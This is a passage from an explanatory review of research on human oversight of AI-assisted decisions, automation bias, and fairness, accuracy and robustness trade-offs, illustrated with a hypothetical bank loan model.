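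Participants relied on the model more when its confidence was high, as they should, but their final decisions were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge that the model lacks. If a case is hard for both, a person who sees a low confidence score has reason to doubt the model but still lacks a better answer. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants how much each fact had contributed to a prediction, and this had no noticeable effect on whether people trusted the right predictions.

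Newer experiments also find that information about an AI often affects people's confidence or willingness to follow it more than their judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the answers of an AI that they knew to be about 76% accurate. They could have expected about 76% if they had accepted all of its answers, so they relied on it too little. Explanations then raised their confidence, but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, but the shortfall from 76% is too large to depend on a few of them.

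*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. The presentation changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished good advice from bad. When people overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. Overriding at random would have added at least three errors for each one it corrected, so participants were not much better than chance at choosing when to override.

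In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's advice was correct, but the AI's level of certainty affected their confidence more. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict did not change people's confidence or how much they said they relied on the AI. *AI Advice Suppresses People's Willingness to Say "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that AI advice made people less willing to admit they were unsure, even when the advice was wrong and they had a reason to be accurate. In one of its experiments, access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 17 percentage points, or about 11 when more was at stake. For a loan officer, "I don't know" can be the right response, since it leads to a request for more documents or a second opinion.

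Most participants in such experiments are not professionals, but experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience.

The most encouraging results come from telling people where a model fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and some had answers from an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate overall. Others had the same AI's answers and also saw its accuracy on the types of case it handled badly, which made up ten of the 30 cases.

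These descriptions could raise accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes on the cases that carried a warning and relied on the AI more for the rest. Their ratings of how trustworthy or helpful the AI was did not change significantly. The benefit did not appear everywhere, because a warning adds little when people can already see the mistake, or when they know the answer is wrong but cannot correct it. If the bank's dashboard shows that the model often misjudges self-employed applicants, the loan officer can use that information only if they judge those applicants better than the model does.

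### When a person and a model do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To compare tasks scored on different scales, the paper reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

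| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, where the AI alone is better than the person | −0.54 |
| The same, where the person alone is better than the AI | +0.46 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. The results varied widely between experiments, so these averages cannot predict what would happen at a particular bank.

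Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. Their example is the reviews and birds experiment, in which people alone identified 81% of the birds correctly and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. With fake reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The AI's 73% is far below the 90% accuracy that participants had heard about, because the experiment deliberately included many cases that were hard for it. An accuracy figure displayed at the bank can mislead in the same way if the applications that reach the officer are harder than those in the test.

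In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Almost none of these papers were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

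Unlike in the earlier analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This could be because people follow the AI more often when they see explanations, which would help if the AI is the better judge. These comparisons cannot establish the cause, however, because studies that offered explanations may have differed in other ways.

The loan model is more accurate than the officer overall, and in such cases combining the two tends to be less accurate than using the model alone. Where the law or the bank's own rules require a person to decide, the relevant comparison is with the officer working alone, and AI usually improves on that. Vaccaro and colleagues also found in 2026 that pairs tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Following the model for one group only is a simple way to divide the work. However, their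 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate parts in advance, and the average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### Telling people that a model is unfair

A fairness figure can help an overseer only if it changes what the overseer does. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 people do sums, to represent work, and decide how much borrowed money to return, to represent repaying a loan. They then trained models to predict who would do well, including "generic" models that used gender and nationality and "fair" models that did not.

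Each professional then chose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs, with advice from a fair model, advice from a generic model or no advice. The researchers told those with a generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and those with a fair model that relying on it would avoid discrimination by gender and nationality. The researchers also showed how much weight the model gave each characteristic.

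The warning had no measurable effect on reliance. Professionals followed the generic and fair models equally often, and neither closely. Even when the model rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice.

The advice still affected who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The generic models favoured men and Germans, and professionals who received their advice discriminated against women and Italians. Telling them that the model was unfair did not protect applicants. With the fair models, the professionals no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans, so making the model fairer did change outcomes.

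This experiment is closer to the bank's situation than most, since it used lending decisions, professionals and working models. But the professionals' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, not on fairness, so they had little financial reason to heed the warning. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put its interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Hiring experiments in the United States had similar results. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes one in which people's choices reflected the biases of simulated AI recommendations.

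### A fairness display for parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a more hopeful result. They asked 48 non-experts in the United States to grant or deny parole. Half were African-American and half white, and each group had equal numbers of men and women. The cases came from COMPAS, a dataset of real defendants that records who later re-offended. The researchers copied each criminal history across both sexes and both ethnic groups, so that neither sex nor ethnicity predicted re-offending.

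Every participant made parole decisions under three conditions, in varying order. They worked alone, saw an AI's recommendation to grant or deny parole, or saw both the recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. A line on the chart showed the bias's overall size and direction, and bars showed how much each input contributed.

Neither the advice nor the chart came from a working AI. The researchers chose recommendations that matched the true outcomes half the time and generated the bias figures at random. This let them control what participants saw, but it also meant that nobody could improve by learning when to rely on the advice.

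| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Precision of decisions to deny parole | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |
| Average accuracy gap between the sexes | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
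| Average accuracy gap between ethnic groups | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |

Overall accuracy did not change when the chart appeared, and agreement with the AI fell by only about two points, which is not statistically significant. Someone who ignored the advice would have agreed with it half the time, so participants gave some weight to worthless recommendations. The chart made the system significantly harder to use, though most people understood its basics. Participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

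Daish and colleagues base their main conclusion on a shrinking gap in accuracy between groups. For each participant, they calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between the two groups, so that participants with opposite biases would not cancel out, then averaged these differences over all participants. But an absolute difference is never negative, so random errors can only add to the average, and they add most when each participant judges few cases.

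Participants judged four people of each sex and four of each ethnic group when working alone, eight of each with the advice, and 16 of each with the chart. Suppose a participant has no bias and a 60% chance of being right about anyone. With four cases per group, this person might easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. On average, chance alone would produce gaps of about 27 points with four cases per group, 19 with eight and 14 with 16. The reported gaps are 24 to 27, 17 and 11 points, respectively.

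All of the reported gaps are therefore about as large as an unbiased participant would produce, or smaller. They can be smaller because some cases are easier than others, which makes the results less variable than this simple calculation assumes. The measured improvement can be explained without any change in anyone's behaviour. Sampling would also explain why the gap between the sexes shrank about as much as the gap between ethnic groups. This puzzled the researchers, since the chart showed only ethnic bias and nobody had mentioned bias by sex.

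Daish and colleagues anticipated the problem. Before the study, they ran a simulation with synthetic data and found that the different numbers of cases had no significant effect. However, they do not report which measure of the gap they simulated. If the simulation kept the plus and minus signs, the gaps would average about zero with any number of cases, so the problem would not appear. If it removed the signs, the average would have to fall as the number of cases rose. Comparing the same number of cases from each condition would settle the question.

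The improvement in precision, the share of parole denials that went to people who later re-offended, also needs caution. Half of the candidates in each condition re-offended, so any participant with accuracy above 50% must also have precision above 50%. An average precision of 45% alongside an average accuracy of 60% is therefore odd. This may be because the calculation assigned zero precision to participants who denied nobody parole, which would happen most often with only eight cases. The experiment does not establish whether a fairness display makes people's decisions fairer.

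### Oversight and unwarranted trust

Adding an overseer may do harm if people often fail to catch a model's mistakes, because it can make the model look safer than it is. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* makes this argument with two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI to plan treatments. One follows the AI automatically, and the other has doctors review its plans. Many patients would trust the second hospital more, but they would be no safer there if the doctors could not tell good plans from bad ones. There is strong evidence that people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human reduces the risks.

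Patients may expect a doctor to notice errors, explain the diagnosis, consider their circumstances or change the decision if they object. In-Mind points out that each expectation can be false. The doctor may understand the AI no better than the patient does, or have no authority to change its plan. Similarly, an applicant who hears that a loan officer at the bank watches a fairness dashboard could wrongly assume that somebody will act if it shows unfairness.

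The EDPS adds that organisations can deceive themselves in this way. A company that counts on people to catch errors may test its system less thoroughly or release one that is not good enough. When something goes wrong, it may blame the operator and leave the design, workload and procedures unchanged. A clear explanation can also make a flawed recommendation more convincing. In a 2021 study of 220 clinicians that the EDPS cites, incorrect antidepressant recommendations accompanied by simple explanations made treatment choices less accurate.

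Human reviewers sometimes catch an automated system's errors, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites such cases. A reviewer may also be valuable for reasons other than accuracy, such as giving applicants someone to explain themselves to. But these benefits depend on what the reviewer is able to do, so an organisation needs evidence of them before using the reviewer's presence as a reason for trust.

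### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that an overseer must meet to reduce risk reliably:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, the risks and the available remedies.
- **Self-control:** the overseer is able to choose an action and carry it through, which requires attention and a clear mind.
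- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk.

They argue that a person who meets the first three is morally responsible for what happens, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. This is a reason not to blame a loan officer who lacked the information or authority to prevent an unfair decision.

A dashboard mainly gives the officer part of the knowledge needed for oversight (epistemic access). The officer also has to know what the figures mean, which mistakes the model tends to make and what to do about them. The EDPS recommends training that includes examples of the system's failures, because direct experience of failures can reduce automation bias. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers reportedly received too little training to interpret a tool that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. Some followed its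 scores uncritically.

Formal authority to override a model is not enough if using it is difficult. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or banned changes. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that makes no real difference a "pseudo-option". An override button on the officer's screen would be a pseudo-option if the bank penalised anyone who used it.

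Reviewers need enough time, because deciding to override a recommendation takes longer than clicking to accept it. It is also hard to stay attentive when a system rarely fails. Airport security deals with this by occasionally inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and telling screeners whether they spotted them. The bank could do the same with test applications that it knows the model gets wrong.

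Motivation depends heavily on the employer. Staff were supposed to check the debt notices under Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits between 2016 and 2019. But targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many staff processed them without proper review. Professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that they would put their company's interests first, which suggests that a bank cannot rely on its officers' own sense of fairness if its targets reward something else.

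The EDPS also describes ways to keep the overseer's judgement independent. The officer could record a decision before seeing the model's recommendation, or two officers could judge the same application without seeing each other's answers. An outside auditor could examine how often officers agree with the model. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases.

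High agreement can mean either uncritical acceptance or a good system, so the auditor also needs to know how the overrides turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study with human-resources and banking professionals, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The bank's dashboard could show each officer's overrides by group and how many proved right. This record would be lopsided, however, because the bank could check only the overrides that approved an applicant, not those that rejected one.

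## Why improving one property can worsen another

If an applicant complains that the loan model is unfair, the bank may have to give something up to make it fairer. Whether it does depends on how good the model already is and which other properties the bank wants to protect.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose the bank could plot every model it could build, with accuracy on one axis and the true-positive gap on the other. For many of these models, another would have higher accuracy and a smaller gap, so the bank could improve both properties by switching. The remaining models form the trade-off curve, also called the Pareto front. Once the bank uses a model on this curve, it can improve one property only by worsening the other.

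The current model would be below the curve if technicians could retrain it to approve 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in each group. Group A already has these rates, but in group B, 30 more repayers and 10 more non-repayers would get loans. Accuracy would rise from 78% to 80%, and the gap between the groups' true-positive rates would fall from 15 percentage points to zero.

A change that improves two properties can worsen a third. If a repaid loan earns the bank one unit and a default loses it six, the 30 extra repaid loans earn 30 units and the 10 extra defaults lose 60, so the retrained model is fairer and more accurate but less profitable.

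The bank sees only the models it has built, so it cannot easily tell how far they are from the curve. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the best that any model could do. If 70% of applicants with identical applications repay, even an ideal model that approves them all is wrong about 30% of them. Averaging these unavoidable errors over all applicants gives the lowest possible error rate. With a fairness constraint, the best model still ranks people by their chance of repaying but uses a different threshold for each group. Suppose approval rates must be equal for group A, with 600 applicants, and group B, with 400. Under their formula, if group A's threshold rises from 50% to 53.3%, group B's falls from 50% to 45%. The smaller group's threshold moves further because each decision changes its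 approval rate more.

Sharma and colleagues' estimated limit was usually better than anything the competing methods achieved, so it could show technicians how much improvement is still possible. Its accuracy depends on the probabilities used to calculate it, which in practice come from another model. It also applies only to the information the bank already collects, so the whole curve could move if the bank started recording rent payments. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property-tax assessment, cites several cases in which researchers improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had.

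### Fairness definitions against one another

The retrained model treats repayers equally in both groups, and non-repayers too. An approval still means something different in each group. Precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, follows from the base rate and the two approval rates:

precision = (base rate × true-positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

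For group A, with a base rate of two-thirds, this gives 0.533 ÷ (0.533 + 0.067) = 88.9%. For group B, with a base rate of one-half, it gives 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%. The model makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but group B has more non-repayers for every repayer, so a larger share of its approvals go to people who default.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged this relationship to explain a dispute over COMPAS, software that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates,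 if precision and true-positive rates were equal across the two groups, the false-positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. Their first condition is calibration, which means that in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 70%, for example, have the predicted outcome. The second is that people who repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't repay do too. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

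The bank's numbers show why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. If repayers average *s* in both groups and non-repayers average *t*, then:

- group A: 2/3 = (2/3)*s* + (1/3)*t*
- group B: 1/2 = (1/2)*s* + (1/2)*t*

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1/6 = (1/6)(*s* − *t*), so *s* − *t* = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every repayer must score 1 and every non-repayer 0.

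Equal approval rates conflict with both other standards when base rates differ. The table shows one way to meet each standard without changing the bank's decisions for group A.

| | Current model | Equal error rates | Equal precision | Equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B repayers approved, of 200 | 130 | 160 | 80 | 175 |
| Group B non-repayers approved, of 200 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 65 |
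| Precision, A and B | 89%, 81% | 89%, 80% | 89%, 89% | 89%, 73% |
| True-positive gap | 15 points | 0 | 40 points | 7.5 points, favouring B |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 80% | 75% | 79% |

A technician told only to "make the model fairer" could justify approving 80 of group B's repayers or 175 of them.

Even when scores are calibrated, equal precision across groups can disappear once a threshold turns them into decisions. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) offers a method for preserving it. If the scores are wrong by at most 2 percentage points, the method leaves a precision gap of at most 4 percentage points.

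### How much the impossibility results matter in practice

The proofs concern exact equality, which few banks would demand. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that if small gaps are acceptable and base rates differ by less than 20 points between groups, there are many possible combinations of precision and error rates in which each measure differs by no more than 5 points between groups. The bank's base rates differ by about 17 points.

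The retrained loan model would still fail this test, with a precision gap of 8.9 points. It would pass if it approved 30 of group B's non-repayers instead of 40 and still approved as many repayers. Precision in group B would then be 84%, and no gap would exceed 5 points. But the bank would need a model that predicts better for group B for this, and changing the threshold may not be enough.

Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets. For loans in Taiwan, where 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, they found an acceptable selection of people at every selection size they tried. For a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the outcome occurred for 27% of rural students and 9% of urban ones, they found none. The search used people's known outcomes, so a model that has to predict those outcomes might not find a fair selection even where one exists. Dividing people by sex and ethnicity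 together usually makes the differences in base rates larger and a fair selection harder to find.

Base rates can also change in response to decisions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equal precision are possible together if people adjust their behaviour until the groups' base rates match. If complying is consistently harder for one group, matching the base rates requires different rewards for each group. The bank might have to offer group B a larger benefit for repaying, which replaces one inequality with another.

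Meeting every fairness definition on a dashboard would not prove a model fair. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that if two groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, a model can pass any finite list of criteria and still violate another one. But all statistical differences between the groups count under the theorem, including some that may harm nobody. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a "certified fair" label, but a short list of figures can still reveal the harms the bank cares about most.

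### Fairness against accuracy

In the table, moving from equal error rates to equal approval rates lowers accuracy by one point. The bank lends to 40 more people in group B, and 15 of them repay while 25 do not, so it makes ten more mistakes overall.

A fairness constraint adds more expected mistakes when it changes decisions about people further from the borderline. Approving someone with a 49% chance of repaying, instead of rejecting them, adds only 0.02 expected mistakes, while approving someone with a 20% chance adds 0.6. A well-designed constraint changes the decisions closest to the borderline first, so the first steps towards fairness add few mistakes and later steps add more.

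Recent experiments mostly fit this pattern. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), accuracy on four datasets stayed fairly stable under mild fairness constraints and fell visibly under strong ones. The results were erratic on a German credit dataset with only 1,000 people. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) found differences in accuracy of at most 6 percentage points across five datasets, and none on two of them. A 6-point difference would still mean 60 more wrong recommendations per thousand applicants at the bank.

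The size of the trade-off also depends on the method. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) compares several methods on COMPAS data. An unconstrained model was 68.1% accurate, with a gap in error rates of 24.2 points. The paper's own method cut the gap to 13.0 points at 67.8% accuracy, a loss too small to distinguish from chance. Two older methods reduced accuracy to about 60% and left a gap of more than 20 points. Both models were far below the curve of best achievable trade-offs, so anyone who tried only those two methods would have overestimated how much accuracy must be given up for fairness.

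Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested the use of separate thresholds for each group in eight evaluations that included consumer and agricultural lending. The method reduced the gap in approval rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap began above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it began below 5 points. It chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives rare and common outcomes equal weight, so it can lower ordinary accuracy even without the fairness constraint. A technician therefore has to measure any loss of accuracy on the bank's own model, and should leave a nearly fair model alone unless a test on new data shows a benefit.

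Some researchers argue that a measured loss of accuracy can be an illusion, because accuracy is measured against recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Suppose the bank used to write off late loans sooner in group B, so that ten people recorded as defaulters would have repaid. If the equal-approval model approves those ten and the equal-error model rejects them, correcting the records raises the equal-approval model's accuracy from 79% to 80% and lowers the equal-error model's from 80% to 79%.

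*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes earlier work by Wick and colleagues, who found that fairness and accuracy rose together when they simulated unbiased outcomes. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative ones in the training data, which lowered the group's true-positive rate and harmed fairness much more than having too few of its members in the data. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that estimates of the cost of making COMPAS fairer are also flawed, because the inputs are imprecise measures of what courts want to know.

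A lower accuracy figure may therefore not mean worse decisions, but these arguments do not establish that any particular bank's records are biased. In the simulations, researchers knew the correct outcomes because they had created them. A bank would need separate evidence of bias, such as an audit of how staff treated late payments in each group. Without that evidence, it could dismiss any loss of accuracy as the result of bad data.

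### Robustness against accuracy

A model can be accurate because it combines many weak clues, each of which an attacker can easily change. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) built an artificial example in which this makes a trade-off between accuracy and robustness unavoidable.

Each case belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One reliable input matches the class 95% of the time. There are also 900 weak inputs, each of which varies randomly around a mean of 0.1 for class +1 and −0.1 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak input has the correct sign only 54% of the time, but the average of all 900 has the correct sign 99.9% of the time because most of the random variation cancels out.

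If an attacker can change every input by up to 0.2, they can move each weak input's typical value from 0.1 to −0.1, or the reverse, so the average is now wrong 99.9% of the time. The same change is too small to turn the reliable input from +1 to −1. A model that uses only the reliable input therefore keeps its 95% accuracy under attack, but when nobody attacks, it is almost 5 points less accurate than a model that uses the average.

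Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this example, any model with at least 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack, however it combines the inputs. At the bank, the reliable input might be a previous default, and the weak inputs might be hundreds of small spending patterns that an applicant could adjust.

The trade-off between accuracy and robustness may be avoidable on real data. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how much images from different classes differ in a standard set of small photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the closest pair from different classes differed by about 0.21 in at least one colour value, while a typical attack changes each value by at most 0.031. In principle, a model could therefore classify all these images correctly both before and after such an attack. The loss of accuracy in practice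 would then come from how engineers train models and how well the models generalise to new images.

This reply works less well for loans. Two applicants can submit identical forms even though only one will repay, so there is no minimum distance between the application data of repayers and non-repayers. A model that is insensitive to small changes in income will also be insensitive to some real differences in income.

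*Trustworthy AI*, a 2021 survey by Li, Qi and colleagues, reports that some robust algorithms generalised better, but that adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs, could lower accuracy on ordinary ones. There is still little evidence for credit. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) notes a lack of case studies on attacks against high-risk systems such as credit scoring, and of a standard measure for comparing models' robustness. A bank would have to estimate the trade-off between robustness and accuracy for its own model, using changes that its applicants could realistically make.

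### Robustness against fairness

Making a model more robust overall can leave some people much less protected than others. The best-known evidence comes from *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu et al., 2021), which used adversarial training on a model that sorts photographs into ten classes.

| | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 93% | 67% |
| Cats | 65% | 17% |

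An average over all ten classes would hide this difference. Cats are harder to tell apart from other animals than cars are from other objects, so a small change more often causes the model to misclassify a cat. Adversarial training can widen such differences, because making the model robust reduces its accuracy more on the hard classes.

Later methods reduce the problem by treating classes differently during training. Xu and colleagues gave more weight to poorly protected classes and adjusted the size of the practice attacks. In *CFA*, Wei and colleagues (2023) chose training settings separately for each class, which improved both overall robustness and the robustness of the weakest classes. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reports that two more passes through the training data were enough to make an already robust model fairer without lowering its overall accuracy or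 robustness. The training method had therefore partly caused the original imbalance, which could be reduced without a matching loss elsewhere.

Groups A and B differ from cats and cars because they are groups of people who can receive any of the model's predictions, not classes that it predicts. The same mechanism could still affect the bank if more of group B's applicants are close to the threshold. Suppose that, of the 60 correct recommendations that a 5% error in stated income could reverse, 24 were in group A and 36 in group B. Robust accuracy would then be 76% for A and 66% for B, compared with 72% overall. Misstated incomes would double the accuracy gap between the groups from 5 points to 10, but a sensor that measures only overall robust accuracy would not show this.

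These comparisons rarely cover resilience. They test a model before and after an attack, but do not measure recovery. Teixeira and colleagues' audit tool covers seven dimensions, including fairness and robustness, but not resilience. Yet resilience could conflict with fairness. After the dishonest broker's attack, for example, the fastest way to recover might be to restore last year's model, which could bring back a fairness problem that the bank had since fixed. Without measurements of recovery, nobody can draw a trade-off curve between resilience and fairness.

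### Causal models as a way out

*Position* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, explains many of these conflicts in the same way. Fairness, robustness and privacy each require a model's behaviour to stay the same when something changes, whether that is a person's group (fairness), the surroundings (robustness) or the inclusion of one person's record in the training data (privacy). Accuracy conflicts with these requirements because a model can become more accurate by using any pattern that helps predict the outcome, including patterns linked to group membership or to one particular place.

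They argue that engineers make the conflict worse by suppressing all such patterns equally. A causal model instead represents which factors influence which others. At the bank, age might affect repayment through income, which the bank could consider a legitimate reason. Age might also be linked to postcode, which the bank could consider an unfair substitute for age. With a causal model, engineers could remove the influence of postcode and keep that of income.

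Binkyte and colleagues tested the idea by predicting which of 6,000 simulated hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Age affected readmission directly and also through laboratory results and insurance type. The researchers treated only the route through laboratory results as fair. The hospital also mattered, through both real policy differences and misleading marks in its measurements.

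A simulation study compared five methods. The first used all the patient data without correction, the second added random noise to protect privacy, and the third penalised differences in predictions between age groups. The fourth used partial causal knowledge and data from several simulated hospitals. The fifth used the full causal diagram to choose its inputs, keeping only the laboratory results and the hospital. The full causal method scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. The partial causal method scored best on robustness, measured as performance at a hospital missing from the training data. The simulation included no deliberate attacks.

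The result supports the idea less strongly than four wins out of five suggest:

- **Fairness:** the measure was how much predictions changed with insurance type. The causal model did not use insurance type, so it could not lose.
- **Explainability:** the measure was how much of the prediction came from approved inputs. The causal model used no others, so its perfect score was also guaranteed.
- **Privacy:** the attack tried to work out each patient's insurance type, so leaving that input out helped here as well.
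- **Accuracy:** only the causal model received the hospital's identity directly. Insurance type really did affect readmission in the simulation, so removing it should not have improved the best possible accuracy. The extra input is the likelier explanation.

Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also tested only one simulated world, whose causal diagram they knew because they had designed it. A fairer test would give every method the hospital's identity, vary the simulated world and include some errors in the diagram. Still, the simulation shows that penalising age differences can also weaken the legitimate influence of laboratory results and so reduce accuracy. Engineers can avoid that kind of loss when they know which influences to remove.

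Causal modelling cannot remove the conflict between fairness definitions. If a causal loan model approved 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both groups, its precision would still be 88.9% for group A and 80% for group B, because the arithmetic does not depend on how the bank chose the inputs. A causal diagram also cannot determine which influences are fair. It might show that group B's lower incomes explain much of its lower repayment rate, but someone would still have to decide whether the bank may count those incomes against its applicants.

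## Whose requirements set the balance and why it has to be reset

Suppose the bank's technicians offer it two new loan models, P and Q.

| | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Q | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Fairness here is the selection-rate ratio, and robustness is accuracy under a stated attack. A rejected applicant from group B and a fraud investigator could agree on all four numbers and still want different models. The bank can find out which balances are possible by measuring the trade-off curve, but somebody has to decide whether 0.16 more fairness is worth 0.12 less robustness.

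### How people state what they want

The bank could explain several fairness metrics to people and ask them to choose. *EARN Fairness* (2024) tried this with 18 people who had no background in AI. The participants explored a credit-rating model on a dashboard, then ranked their top three of eight metrics. Seven put conditional statistical parity first, which compares approval rates only among people who share a relevant feature, such as type of job. Six chose counterfactual fairness, which requires an applicant's result to stay the same if only a trait such as gender were different. Nobody put equal approval rates first, although researchers use that metric more than any other.

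A list like this limits people to definitions that experts have already written, and eight of the 18 found the tool mentally demanding. A ranking also doesn't show how much more someone values one property than another. Someone who ranks fairness above robustness might accept a large loss of robustness for a small gain in fairness, or only a small loss.

People can compare whole models without using the formulas. If an applicant prefers Q to P, the bank learns that she would give up 0.12 of robustness to gain 0.16 of fairness, but not how much further she would go or why. More comparisons would narrow this down. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes conjoint analysis, in which people choose between invented combinations of qualities and a statistician works out how much each quality mattered to them. Waggoner has not tried it on real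 people, who may not answer consistently.

People often judge the same case differently when they see it again. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 such pairs, six of which appeared twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, they departed from their own most common answer 6% of the time on the easiest repeated pair and about 20% on the hardest. That 20% is high, since someone tossing a coin would do so only 34% to 38% of the time. More than a thousand other participants dropped out or failed attention checks, and they may have been even less consistent.

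Case judgements also don't show people's reasons. Some participants relied more and more on the one or two facts they cared about most. They may have been working out what they believed or getting tired, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

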